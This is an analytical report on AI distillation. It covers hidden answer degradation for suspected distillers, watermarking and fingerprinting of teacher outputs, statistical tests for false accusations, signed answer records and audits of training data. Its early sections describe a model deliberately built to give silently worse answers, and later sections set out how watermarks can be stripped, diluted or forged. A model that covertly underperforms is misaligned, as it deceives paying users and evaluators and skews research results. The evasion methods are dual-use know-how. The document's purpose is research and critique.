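The mistakes would fall more often on users whose legitimate work resembles distillation, because every distillation method that the Frontier Model Forum describes also has benign uses. A teacher may ask for step-by-step solutions to hundreds of problems, and a software company may have a model grade thousands of its own chatbot's replies. When a reseller sends distillers' and other customers' requests through one account, altering that account's answers may affect many people who are not distilling.

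Users who get a refusal or a notice can rephrase the question, complain or try another model, but those who unknowingly get a worse answer may act on it, for example by installing faulty code. They also pay full price. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus at launch, so they might have paid double for answers no better than Opus's.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic's earlier safeguards were often too sensitive, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits user complaints with helping to make them more precise, but users can't report false positives they don't know about. The provider could still check a sample of flagged accounts, but it would be judging its own mistakes, and outsiders would find it hard to notice if the safeguard gradually covered more requests. Outsiders also couldn't easily check Anthropic's claim of "very few false positives".

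### Benchmarks and research

Testing a model can look like distilling it. A tester running a benchmark sends hundreds or thousands of similar questions from one account in a short time, often asking the model to show its reasoning. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 60% when the provider weakens its answers. If the provider weakens a quarter of its answers, the model scores 75%. A competitor that scores 77% then looks better, although it is worse. The tester has no reason to doubt the result, and repeating the test may give the same wrong score.

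When a fallback is visible, testers can account for its effect on scores. Anthropic publishes some results for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model without certain safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%. Anthropic explains that Fable scores slightly lower on some tests because its safeguards send certain requests to Opus 4.8. Readers can see how much the safeguards lower the scores, and outside testers can count the fallback notices in their own runs.

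Experiments that compare two ways of using a model are even more vulnerable. A researcher might test whether a model solves more problems when it explains each step. If requests for explanations trigger hidden changes and other requests don't, the researcher will conclude that explaining makes the model worse. Changes of style that leave every answer correct could still mislead someone studying how the model reasons.

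Fable's original policy posed a particular difficulty for safety research, because work such as training a model to behave safely is close to frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the many friends its author spoke to in the field could tell whether the policy covered their work, which made them very hesitant to use Fable. Some of them study whether models secretly underperform, which Anthropic had deliberately built Fable to do.

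That hesitation can spread to users who get unaltered answers. SecureWorld notes that any heavy user may reasonably wonder whether they are getting worse answers, now that the government has publicly recommended hidden changes. When a model performs badly, users can't tell whether it made an ordinary mistake or the provider intervened.

The agencies propose an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom providers should tell about changes. This would protect the best-known testing organisations, but may not cover a student or a small company that runs its own comparison. Evaluators would also have to identify themselves, and a provider that knows which account belongs to an evaluator could give that account better answers than customers get. An evaluator could avoid this by testing through an ordinary account, but it would then lose the exception and might receive the altered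 answers meant for distillers.

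## Fingerprints that reveal whether a model was trained on another's outputs

Providers hide reasoning and alter answers to stop a student model from learning from them. They can also examine the student afterwards for evidence of distillation. A fingerprint is a detectable trait that identifies a model or shows that its developer trained it on another model's outputs. Most published fingerprints begin as a watermark in the teacher's text, which the student picks up by learning to imitate that text.

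### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the design that much later work builds on. Before the teacher writes each word, the provider's software uses the previous word to seed a random number generator, which picks a fixed share γ of the vocabulary as the "green list". The software then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green word. (Real systems work with tokens, and many use several previous tokens and a secret key.)

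In the earlier example, the teacher completes "The dog chased the" with scores of 6 for "cat", 4 for "squirrel" and 0 for "theorem". If only "squirrel" is green and δ is 2, its score rises to 6, and the teacher writes "cat" and "squirrel" about half the time each. After a different word, "cat" may be green instead, so a reader sees no consistent preference. When one word is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the extra score seldom changes the choice, which protects accuracy but leaves little trace of the watermark.

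Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the green lists and count the green words in a text:

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

$G$ is the number of green words and $T$ is the total number of words. Unmarked text would contain $\gamma T$ green words on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation, or how far the count typically strays from that average by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a $z$ above 4 as a detection. Unmarked text scores that high about three times in 100,000. The examples below use $\gamma = 0.25$.

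| Text | Words | Green words | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passage from the teacher | 200 | 80 (40%) | 50 | 4.9 |
| Short sample from a student | 200 | 52 (26%) | 50 | 0.3 |
| Long sample from the same student | 100,000 | 26,000 (26%) | 25,000 | 7.3 |

The student's text has a slightly higher share of green words than chance would produce, a difference that is meaningless in a 200-word sample. Over 100,000 words, an unmarked model would reach the same share about once in seven trillion tests, provided that each word is an independent draw with a 25% chance of being green.

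Raw text breaks that condition because it repeats word pairs. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a thousand uses of the full name add a thousand green words but only one piece of evidence. If the 100,000 words consisted of 1,000 different word pairs, each repeated 100 times, the true standard deviation would be ten times larger and $z$ would be only 0.73. Testers therefore count each combination of words once.

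Testers often prompt the suspect model with the teacher's marked text, which can cause a less obvious error because an innocent model may repeat phrases from the prompt. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, ran such a test on a model that had never trained on marked text. The average p-value, the probability that an unmarked model would give a result at least as strong, was below $10^{-30}$, even though they had counted each combination only once. When they also excluded word sequences that appeared in the prompt, it rose to 0.42, close to the average of 0.5 expected of an innocent model. A provider that didn't exclude these sequences could wrongly accuse a company with near-total confidence.

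### How a student inherits the watermark

Training makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. If the watermark makes the teacher write "squirrel" half the time instead of 12% of the time, the student learns the higher frequency. It learns this only for contexts in its training text, because the green list after one word can't be predicted from the list after another.

A student model inherits the watermark most strongly when the green list depends on few previous tokens, because short contexts recur more often. Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on watermarked text and scored 30,000 tokens from each. The p-value was about $10^{-44}$ when the list depended on one previous token, $10^{-10}$ with two and 0.04 with four.

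Their main experiment was closer to a real case. A Llama 2 model generated 100,000 instructions and answers, and the researchers fine-tuned an older Llama model, the student, on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. When 5% of the training text was marked, a tester with the student's weights got a p-value below $10^{-5}$. A tester who saw only the student's answers needed about 10% marked text and about 10,000 queries. Neither tester had access to the student's training text.

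The inherited watermark is usually much weaker than the original. In one example from *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025), $z$ fell from about 20 in the teacher's text to about 6 in the trained model's. A teacher can also pass on a watermark without supplying any text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts one in the scores a teacher gives to a student's answers. This could expose a company that uses another developer's model for grading, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did.

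### Antidistillation fingerprinting

A watermark strong enough for a student to inherit can spoil the teacher's text, because it promotes every green word equally, including absurd ones. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, concentrate the changes on words the student is likely to learn from. They reuse the mechanism of antidistillation sampling, which was designed to make the student worse at a task, but aim to make the student write more green words instead.

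The provider again uses a small proxy model as a stand-in for the unknown student. Let $q_t$ be the proxy's probability of writing word $t$ next, $S$ the green list, and $L$ the proxy's total probability of writing a green word. The provider wants the teacher to choose words that would raise $L$ if the proxy trained on them. Calculating this exactly for every word would be too slow, so Xu and colleagues assume that a change to any one word's score matters about as much as a change to any other's. The calculation then reduces to

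$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\big), \qquad L = \sum_{i \in S} q_i$$

The bracket equals $1-L$ for a green word and $-L$ for any other. Multiplying by $q_t$ makes the adjustment large for plausible words and tiny for implausible ones. The teacher adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to each word's log probability, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Suppose "squirrel" and "theorem" are both green, and the proxy gives "cat" 60%, "squirrel" 39% and "theorem" 1%. Then $L$ is 0.4, and the adjustments are −0.24, +0.234 and +0.006. The table compares the two methods at strengths where both favour "squirrel" over "cat" by about the same amount.

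| Next word | Unmarked teacher | Green-list watermark (δ = 5) | Antidistillation fingerprint (λ = 10.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| squirrel | 12% | 94% | 95% |
| theorem | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The ordinary watermark makes the teacher write "theorem" about ten times as often as the fingerprint does. A real vocabulary has thousands of words that would be just as absurd here, so the total difference is much larger.

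To test a suspect model, the provider measures $g$, the average share of green words the model writes after $n$ different contexts. The p-value is at most $\exp(-2n(g-\gamma)^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, as in these experiments, this bound is about 0.0003 for a student that writes 52% green words over 10,000 contexts. The bound is more cautious than the $z$ test, which would give a p-value about ten times smaller.

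Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy. The student was either the same Qwen model or a Llama model of similar size. The teacher answered 7,473 school mathematics problems and 8,192 conversational prompts, and a separate set of Qwen models handled short programming tasks. In all three areas, the fingerprint generally gave stronger evidence than the ordinary watermark at the same loss of quality.

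The detection experiment on mathematics used 100 student models trained on marked text and 100 trained on unmarked text. In the most realistic version, the student and proxy came from different families, and the tester saw only the student's output and didn't have its exact training text. At a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked students, the fingerprint identified 55% of the marked ones, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark. The true rate of false accusations may still be above zero, because a test that wrongly flags 3% of unmarked students would flag none out of 100 about one time in twenty.

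At the strength that produced this detection rate, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% at a milder setting. Xu and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of about 13 percentage points. They also expect providers to mark only suspicious requests, in which case honest customers whose work resembles distillation would again get worse answers.

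The tester needs the secret key and many contexts that resemble the student's training data, but doesn't need to know the student's architecture. In the experiments, the tester produced these contexts by having the teacher answer the same prompts again. A provider could do this if it had logged the suspected accounts' prompts. Otherwise it would have to guess them, and the evidence would probably be weaker. If the student's weights are public, the tester can read the probabilities of green words directly, which takes fewer queries than sampling.

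### Claude's watermark and other subtle traces

Claude models released since August 2026 carry a watermark that affects the text much less. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that changes only the source of randomness. When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, a secret key and the preceding few words determine which one Claude writes. Across many contexts, each word still appears as often as it would have without the watermark.

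Technology writer John Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that a writing tool shouldn't give up any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues. Anthropic cites a trial in which Google DeepMind used the method on part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. This is good evidence against a loss that users would notice, and far better than the results for antidistillation fingerprinting. But Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, warn that a guarantee for a single answer may not hold over the many exchanges people have with a model.

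Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, but students can inherit this kind of watermark too. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that SynthID and two other designs all passed from teacher to student through reasoning traces. That test used the student's predictions, and such a subtle watermark is much harder to find when the tester has only the student's text.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more sensitive test for this situation. The tester collects the suspect's answers and calculates how training on them would shift the weights of a small "probe" model. The tester then does the same with text that the teacher generated under the real key and under, for example, 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used for customers. After removing the shifts that ordinary models' text also causes, the tester ranks the keys by how closely their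 shifts match the suspect's. If the suspect is innocent, the real key would rank first only once in 1,000 tests.

Chang and colleagues tried this test on 1,200 student models that had learned mathematics from a watermarked teacher. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one previous token and 45% when it depended on three. The older word-counting test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The new test still worked after the student was compressed or trained further with reinforcement learning, although more training on unmarked text weakened it. The students had at most 8.2 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the test would work on a frontier model.

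Claude's watermark would probably be least useful for programming, a main target of the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns, because code often has to be exact, which leaves few choices that could be used to embed a watermark. The watermark also came too late for the dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. In mid-August, Anthropic was still working to add the watermark to existing models.

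Unmarked text may leave traces too. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some "shadow" models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measured which group a suspect model resembled when it predicted the teacher's text. In a small trial, the test identified every distilled suspect at a 2% significance level. Anyone could in principle run this kind of test on K3, whose weights are public, but training comparable shadow models with 2.8 trillion parameters would be impractical. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) instead uses questions designed to draw characteristic answers from the teacher. A student trained on the teacher's ordinary outputs matched 88% of those answers, compared with 31% for the same model before training.

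### Ways to lose, dilute or forge the evidence

A distiller can have another model paraphrase the teacher's answers before training on them, and a paraphrased proof can still teach the student the same method. Light editing doesn't remove a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a marked text of 1,000 words with half the vocabulary green. Even an editor who knew the rule and changed 200 words could make at most 400 words break it, which would leave $z$ at 6.3. Removing the watermark would require changing roughly a quarter of the words. But AI companies can rewrite text cheaply, and Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark.

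*Asking Back* (2026) puts the watermark in the teacher's conversational behaviour instead of its choice of words, so the watermark might survive paraphrasing. But a model that has already been through assistant training may behave that way anyway, and testers could wrongly conclude that it learned the behaviour from the teacher.

Later training also weakens the evidence. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a marked student further on human-written text, the p-value rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. That would still be strong evidence, but the student had trained only briefly on the new text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students can lose a learned watermark when they train on normal text.

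Mixing several teachers dilutes each one's watermark. If a developer divided its training text equally among 18 teachers, the number the American agencies listed for Moonshot, each would supply 5.6% of the text. In the conditions Sander and colleagues tested, that share would be barely detectable with access to the student's weights and undetectable without it. Antidistillation fingerprints also weaken as the marked share falls, and below some level they do no better than ordinary watermarks. Tests that don't use watermarks can mislead because, as *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes, most leading models may have learned from one another's outputs, so a student can resemble a teacher it has never queried.

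*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* shows that a student can learn to write text that the teacher's detector recognises, which makes forgery possible. The paper warns that someone could use this to damage the teacher's reputation. A forger could also frame another developer by publishing a useful dataset that carries Claude's watermark and waiting for the developer to train on it. Song and Shahabi write that an unforgeable watermark would substantially strengthen a claim of distillation. They think one is feasible, but existing designs offer only limited protection and are not robust enough to editing.

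The hardest problem may be text that honest customers publish. Companies use Claude to tidy or translate press releases, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that these documents could carry the watermark. Contract workers who write training data for a developer may also secretly use a chatbot. A watermark test usually assumes that an innocent model's text is independent of the key. Song and Shahabi consider this assumption too narrow, because people can't realistically avoid all contact with watermarked models. So even a tiny p-value, like any other resemblance to the teacher, wouldn't show how the developer obtained the text.

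A provider could reduce this ambiguity by using a separate watermark key for accounts it strongly suspects. Honest customers would rarely publish text marked with that key, so finding that watermark in a student model would point more directly to those accounts. Claude's watermark doesn't work this way, since Anthropic says it carries no information about the user or organisation.

### False accusations

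A provider that tests 100 innocent models at a 1% false positive rate should expect one false accusation, and has a 63% chance of making at least one. If it also tests five distilled models and catches 55% of them, it should expect about three correct accusations for each false one, which is a poor basis for sanctions.

A stricter threshold with an error rate of 0.01% would reduce the average number of false accusations among the 100 innocent models to 0.01, but the test would also miss more distillers. The ranking test would need 9,999 decoy keys to reach that rate. The provider must also count every test it runs. If it tries ten subjects on each model and reports only the most incriminating result, it has run 1,000 tests and should expect ten false positives at the 1% level.

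*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of finding a model's ancestors in a large pool of candidates.

1. Give the suspect and every candidate the same prompts, and measure how far each candidate's responses differ from the suspect's.
2. Find the candidate that is unusually close to the suspect, compared with the pool's average.
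3. For each prompt, randomly shuffle the measured distances among the candidates. Repeat this 1,000 times to learn how close the best match would be by luck.
4. If luck produces such a close match in no more than 5% of the shuffles, add the candidate to the list of likely ancestors and repeat the process with the remaining candidates. Otherwise, stop.

With enough prompts, the method guarantees that its list includes every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. In one test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it included both 96% of the time and listed an average of 2.1 models. When Qiu and colleagues tested pools with no ancestor, competing methods, which judge each candidate separately, produced more false positives as the pool grew. Their own method remained fairly stable because it compares the candidates with one another.

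The 95% guarantee limits the chance of missing a true ancestor, which is different from the chance of accusing an innocent developer. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a close relative of the true source, which the method may list too. The method traces models made by fine-tuning or compressing a copy of an existing model, rather than by training on its outputs. Qiu and colleagues tested such models up to 3 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well the method would identify a teacher from its outputs alone. A provider searching for distilled models could still apply the same principle by controlling the error rate of the whole search instead of each comparison.

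### Who can check a watermark

If a provider published its watermark key, anyone could look for the watermark, but distillers could also remove it more easily and forgers could copy it. Anthropic keeps its key secret and said in August that it would soon offer a detection service. Customers would still have to trust Anthropic's answer.

Anyone can check a signature like the testing firm Alder's. Anthropic's Claude attaches a signed note to images and some other files, in an open format called C2PA that any compatible tool can read. But a student model doesn't inherit a signature from the text it trains on. A watermark can leave evidence in the student, but the accuser holds the key needed to check it.

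A provider could try 1,000 watermark keys on a competitor's model and announce only the best match, which would look like a one-in-a-thousand result. To rule this out, the provider could publish a hash of its key before it begins marking text. In a dispute, it would give the key to an independent auditor, who would check it against the hash, choose the prompts and decoy keys, and run the test. The auditor could then publish a signed result without revealing the key.

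The provider's logs would strengthen the case by showing which accounts received the marked answers. Song and Shahabi treat a complete record of a model's prompts and answers as the ideal standard for deciding whether a text came from that model. An accused developer could respond with records of its training data, which might show that the text came from a public dataset.

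## Signed records of which model gave an answer

Watermarks and fingerprints help a provider find out who has learned from its model. Customers instead need to know whether the answers they receive came from the model they are paying for. This problem is worst for people who buy through resellers, as many researchers do in countries where the official services aren't available.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited this market and identified 17 unofficial services, or "shadow APIs", in the code behind 187 research papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 services.

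The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses that are each advertised as offering one model). They sent every endpoint questions chosen to bring out differences between models, and compared the replies with those of known models. Eleven endpoints, or 46%, matched a model other than the one advertised. When the researchers tested the method on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of those offering the advertised model. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one endpoint in a set of 24, on average.

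Some of the 11 failures are hard to explain as fraud. In four of them, the replies matched a stronger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 when the customer had ordered GPT-5 mini, and such a swap is unlikely to save the seller money. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored within 8 percentage points of the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. The test probably misidentified the model in those two cases, because one as small as GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to score that high.

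Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services, but its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 84% through Google's API to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning to lower their costs, though they couldn't confirm it. A reseller's price did not predict how much accuracy its customers lost.

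Buyers can run such tests, but a reseller can switch models after passing. Some resellers now display badges on their pricing pages for models that they say have passed verification, but customers cannot confirm this. Zhang and colleagues ask the official providers to offer a simple identity check instead.

### How AEX signs an answer

*AEX* (Guan, March 2026) proposes that providers attach a signed record to each answer. The design uses the same kind of signature as the testing firm Alder, but the signer vouches for one request and its answer.

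Suppose a customer wants an answer from a fictional provider, Cedar, and sends the request through a reseller, Rowan.

1. The customer's software puts the request in a standard form. Programs can write the same request with different spacing, field order or number formats, and each version would have an unrelated hash. For example, `{"temperature": 1.0, "model": "cedar-large"}` becomes `{"model":"cedar-large","temperature":1}`.
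2. The software hashes the standard form together with a nonce, a random value that it uses only once. Suppose the hash begins with 41c7. The software sends the request and the nonce to Rowan, which forwards them to Cedar.
3. Cedar computes the same hash from the request it receives. It then runs the model and hashes the answer, which gives 9e02.
4. Cedar signs a record containing both hashes, the nonce, its own web address and the name of its key, and attaches the record to the answer.
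5. The customer's checker finds Cedar's public key at a fixed location under that web address and verifies the signature. It also recomputes both hashes from the customer's copy of the request and the answer that arrived.

Anyone can set up a website and publish a key, so the checker also needs a list of signers the customer trusts.

Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. In that case, Cedar links the pieces in a chain of hashes:

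$$c_0 = h(r, e), \qquad c_i = h\big(c_{i-1},\ h(i, m_i)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the hash function, $m_i$ is the $i$-th piece, $r$ is the hash of the customer's request, and $e$ is the hash of the request Cedar actually ran. The full formula also includes fixed labels that distinguish different kinds of hash. Cedar signs the final value. Each value depends on all the pieces before it, so the final value won't match if anyone has changed, removed or reordered a piece.

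Rowan may change a request for a good reason, such as to delete a phone number the customer left in it. The shortened request has a different hash, say 5b30, so the check would normally fail. AEX lets Rowan sign a receipt for the change from 41c7 to 5b30. Cedar includes the receipt in its record, and the checker accepts the change if the customer trusts Rowan to make it. If another intermediary then changes the request, its receipt must start from 5b30, so the receipts connect the request the customer wrote to the one Cedar ran. Similar receipts cover changes to the answer.

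The table follows the same request when Rowan or Cedar is dishonest.

| What happens | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Rowan asks Cedar for a smaller model | The request's hash doesn't match |
| Rowan answers with another company's model | Cedar's signature is missing |
| Rowan reuses Cedar's record from an earlier answer | The nonce and the hashes don't match |
| Rowan rewrites a sentence of the answer | The answer's hash doesn't match |
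| Rowan cuts off the end of a streamed answer | The final signature is missing |
| Rowan adds a limit on reasoning | A mismatch, but only if the customer chose to protect that setting |
| Rowan adds an instruction to keep answers short, and signs a receipt labelled as routine formatting | Nothing, if the customer trusts Rowan's receipts |
| Cedar runs a smaller model than it advertises | Nothing |

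The limit on reasoning may explain the MedQA results. Gateways often add harmless fields to a request, such as tracking numbers, so AEX lets the customer protect either the whole request or a chosen list of fields. If the list includes the reasoning setting and the customer left it blank, the hash covers the blank, and Rowan can't fill it in unnoticed.

In the last two cases, the customer has trusted a dishonest signer. Rowan's receipt contains only two hashes and a short label, so the customer can't read the instruction Rowan added. Cedar's signature shows that Cedar vouches for the answer, but Guan says explicitly that it doesn't prove which weights produced the answer, whether Cedar added hidden instructions, or whether the answer is true. If a provider deliberately weakens its answers to a suspected distiller, those answers will also have valid signatures.

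### Cost and adoption

Guan built a prototype and ran it 100 times across five scenarios. Every answer passed the check, which typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, a negligible delay when a model takes seconds to reply. But Guan used a simple simulator instead of a real model and ran everything on one machine. The test shows that the design works and needs little computation, but not how it would perform for a provider with millions of customers. Nobody has yet published an independent implementation to show that different companies' software would produce the same hashes.

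Getting providers to adopt signed records is the harder problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September and found that none of them issues a certificate for each answer. Google and Anthropic each sign parts of their models' reasoning, but only for their own servers to check. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that every cryptographic or hardware protection against a dishonest provider needs that provider's cooperation.

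Providers do have some reason to cooperate, since a reseller's bad answers damage the reputation of the model it claims to sell. Signed answers could also prevent some billing fraud. Cedar signs the token count as part of the response, so Rowan couldn't inflate it. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a prototype that uses signed receipts from the provider to audit bills. But a signature can't show that the provider counted hidden reasoning tokens honestly.

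### C2PA and the history of a file

The signed notes that Claude attaches to images follow an industry standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 500 members.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how an AI tool should label its work. The tool writes statements, for example that it created an image on 15 March with a trained model, and can add the model's name. It includes a hash of the image and signs the whole record. If someone later edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new record that refers to the original. A viewer can follow the image's history from one signer to the next.

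This suits a photograph or video that passes between many people, but it is less useful to Rowan's customer. An image with Cedar's signature came from Cedar's tool, but Cedar might have made it in response to someone else's request. AEX rules this out by signing the request and the answer together. Neither system can detect when a provider lies about its own model. C2PA (2025) states that the credentials show only whether the provenance data is well-formed, not whether it is "true".

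Plain text is also awkward for C2PA because it has nowhere to store a record. The standard instead encodes the record in invisible characters, which stay with the text when someone copies and pastes it. Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a tool that does this, advises developers to use the method only when no other is feasible. According to a document on the Unicode Consortium's website, the method also breaks the rules for how software may use those characters. A distiller could remove the invisible characters with one line of code.

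### Evidence about the software that ran

Of these approaches, only remote attestation could expose a provider that secretly serves a smaller model. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't easily tamper with. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that customers can trace to the manufacturer. A customer who knows the hash of the correct program can then confirm that the remote machine is running it.

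*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) applies this to single answers. The protected program signs a receipt containing hashes of the model's files, the request, the answer and the hardware's evidence. The provider can publish the correct hash of its model without revealing the weights. Customers who can't download the model could then check which model they are using and whether it is the one a firm such as Alder tested.

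The chain of evidence has several weak points, which Tsyrulnikov describes in unusual detail:

- The receipt covers only the computer's main processor, while large models do most of their work on separate AI chips.
- The model's hash identifies the stored files, but the program may run them in a simplified form to save computing power.
- The hardware usually produces its evidence when the program starts, so the receipt doesn't prove when the program gave a particular answer.
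- The program could sign false hashes, so someone the customer trusts must have inspected its code.
- If the signing key isn't tied to the protected program, an attacker who copies the key can sign fake receipts elsewhere.

Some of the necessary hardware exists. Nvidia sells AI chips with a protected mode, and Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but Ansari found that none of the four providers offers this protection through its model API. Ansari expects that they could offer it within two or three years. A certificate for each answer that also covers the weights and the hardware would take roughly five to ten years. AEX could come sooner because it requires less, and Guan suggests using the two together.

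### A proposal to control what leaves the machine

Tsyrulnikov's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) is also an Internet-Draft, and it addresses distillation directly. Its only author is an independent inventor. The draft is informational, expires in March 2027 and is not a standard.

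Das observes that a customer may be allowed to use a model but not to take everything it computes. In the main example, a company evaluating a model is allowed to receive 100 answers with detailed token probabilities. The protected hardware withholds each answer's probabilities until it has checked the recipient and added one to a counter. The model may still compute the 101st set, but the hardware won't release it. Restoring an old copy of the software, from when the count was 20, doesn't reset the protected counter. If two requests arrive when one release remains, only one succeeds.

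This would protect the probabilities that make white-box distillation efficient. But the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February collected ordinary text, and Das accepts that anyone who can read ordinary answers can still train on them. A limit of 100 also works only if the provider knows who the customer is. Das's demonstration code keeps its counter in an ordinary database, so it lacks the hardware protection the design depends on.

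The idea may be more useful for controlled transparency. A provider could let a named auditor read a fixed number of full reasoning traces, with less risk that a stolen password would expose millions of them.

### What signatures do about distillation

Signed answers would mainly help honest customers. A hospital that buys a model through a gateway could reject answers from a cheaper substitute. Researchers could publish the signed records behind their results, and readers could check that the named provider returned those answers. The records wouldn't show whether the researchers had run the experiment ten times and published only the best run.

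A signature does not stop a student model from learning from the text, and signatures might even help distillers, because resellers can cheat distillers too. Suppose a distiller buys a million of Cedar's answers through Rowan, and Rowan secretly sends 30% of the requests to a cheap model, so the distiller trains on 300,000 answers from a worse teacher. If Cedar signed its answers, the distiller could find the fakes and discard them or refuse to pay for them. Distillers already check for tampering, and signatures would make one part of that checking easy and exact. The distiller could also sell the remaining 700,000 answers, with proof that they were genuine, to buyers who would never need a Cedar account.

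Cedar could stop signing answers to accounts it suspects, but a distiller would notice the missing signatures and know to switch accounts. Honest customers whom Cedar suspected by mistake would also lose their proof. Cedar could instead sign only for customers whose identity it has verified, but then most resellers would get no signatures, and neither would the people who currently have the most trouble telling which model they are using.

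I would expect the effect on distillation to be small either way, because distillers can already detect crude substitutions with statistical tests.

### The privacy cost

AEX's signed records store hashes instead of text, but someone who can guess the text can confirm the guess. Suppose a clinic always asks a model the same question with one of 500 diagnoses filled in. Anyone who has the records and knows the wording can hash all 500 versions and see which one matches. Guan recommends a nonce to make this harder, but in Guan's example the nonce appears openly in the record, so an attacker can include it in each guess. Tsyrulnikov suggests mixing in a secret value instead. Then only people who have the secret can check the record, which makes it less useful as public evidence.

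Signed records can also reveal more than which model gave an answer. An AEX record may name each company that changed a request and the type of change, such as removing sensitive text. In Tsyrulnikov's design, a program signs all its receipts with the same key, so an observer can link them. Using a different key for each customer would prevent this but would require more hardware checks. C2PA's records can include the prompt and any reference images, and an artist who publishes a picture may not realise that the file contains the prompt.

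Signatures also make leaks more damaging. If someone publishes a private conversation with a chatbot today, the user can say it is fake. With a valid signature, anyone can confirm that the provider's model gave those answers to those questions. Details in the questions may identify the user, even though the signature doesn't.

AEX lets a customer control some of what they reveal. To prove what a model answered, the customer can show the answer and the signed record while keeping the request private. With a streamed answer, the customer could in principle also withhold one piece and supply its hash instead. But a piece is often only a word or two, so a reader could work out the missing text by hashing likely words.

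## Could a developer prove that its model was not distilled?

A provider's signature can show which company produced an answer, but not who later trained on it. A developer accused of distillation would have to make a claim about its own training, and the value of that claim depends on what an auditor can check.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model. Newer methods catch more false claims, but several still combine a full training record with spot checks, as the paper's method did.

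### Retraining parts of the record

The developer gives the auditor a training record, which contains

- the training data, in the order the model saw it;
- the code and settings, including the random seeds;
- checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from regular intervals during training.

The auditor could repeat the entire training run, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined. So the auditor picks a few segments. For each one, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. Even two honest runs differ slightly because of random variation in the hardware, so the method measures the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

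$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\big)}$$

$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and $\hat W_i$ is the auditor's result. Suppose $W_i$ and $\hat W_i$ are both 10 units from $W_{i-1}$. If they are 0.5 units apart, $e$ is 0.05, which random variation might explain. If the developer also trained on a secret batch of Claude's answers, they might be 6 units apart, and $e$ would be 0.6. The auditor can set the threshold by training on the same segment several times.

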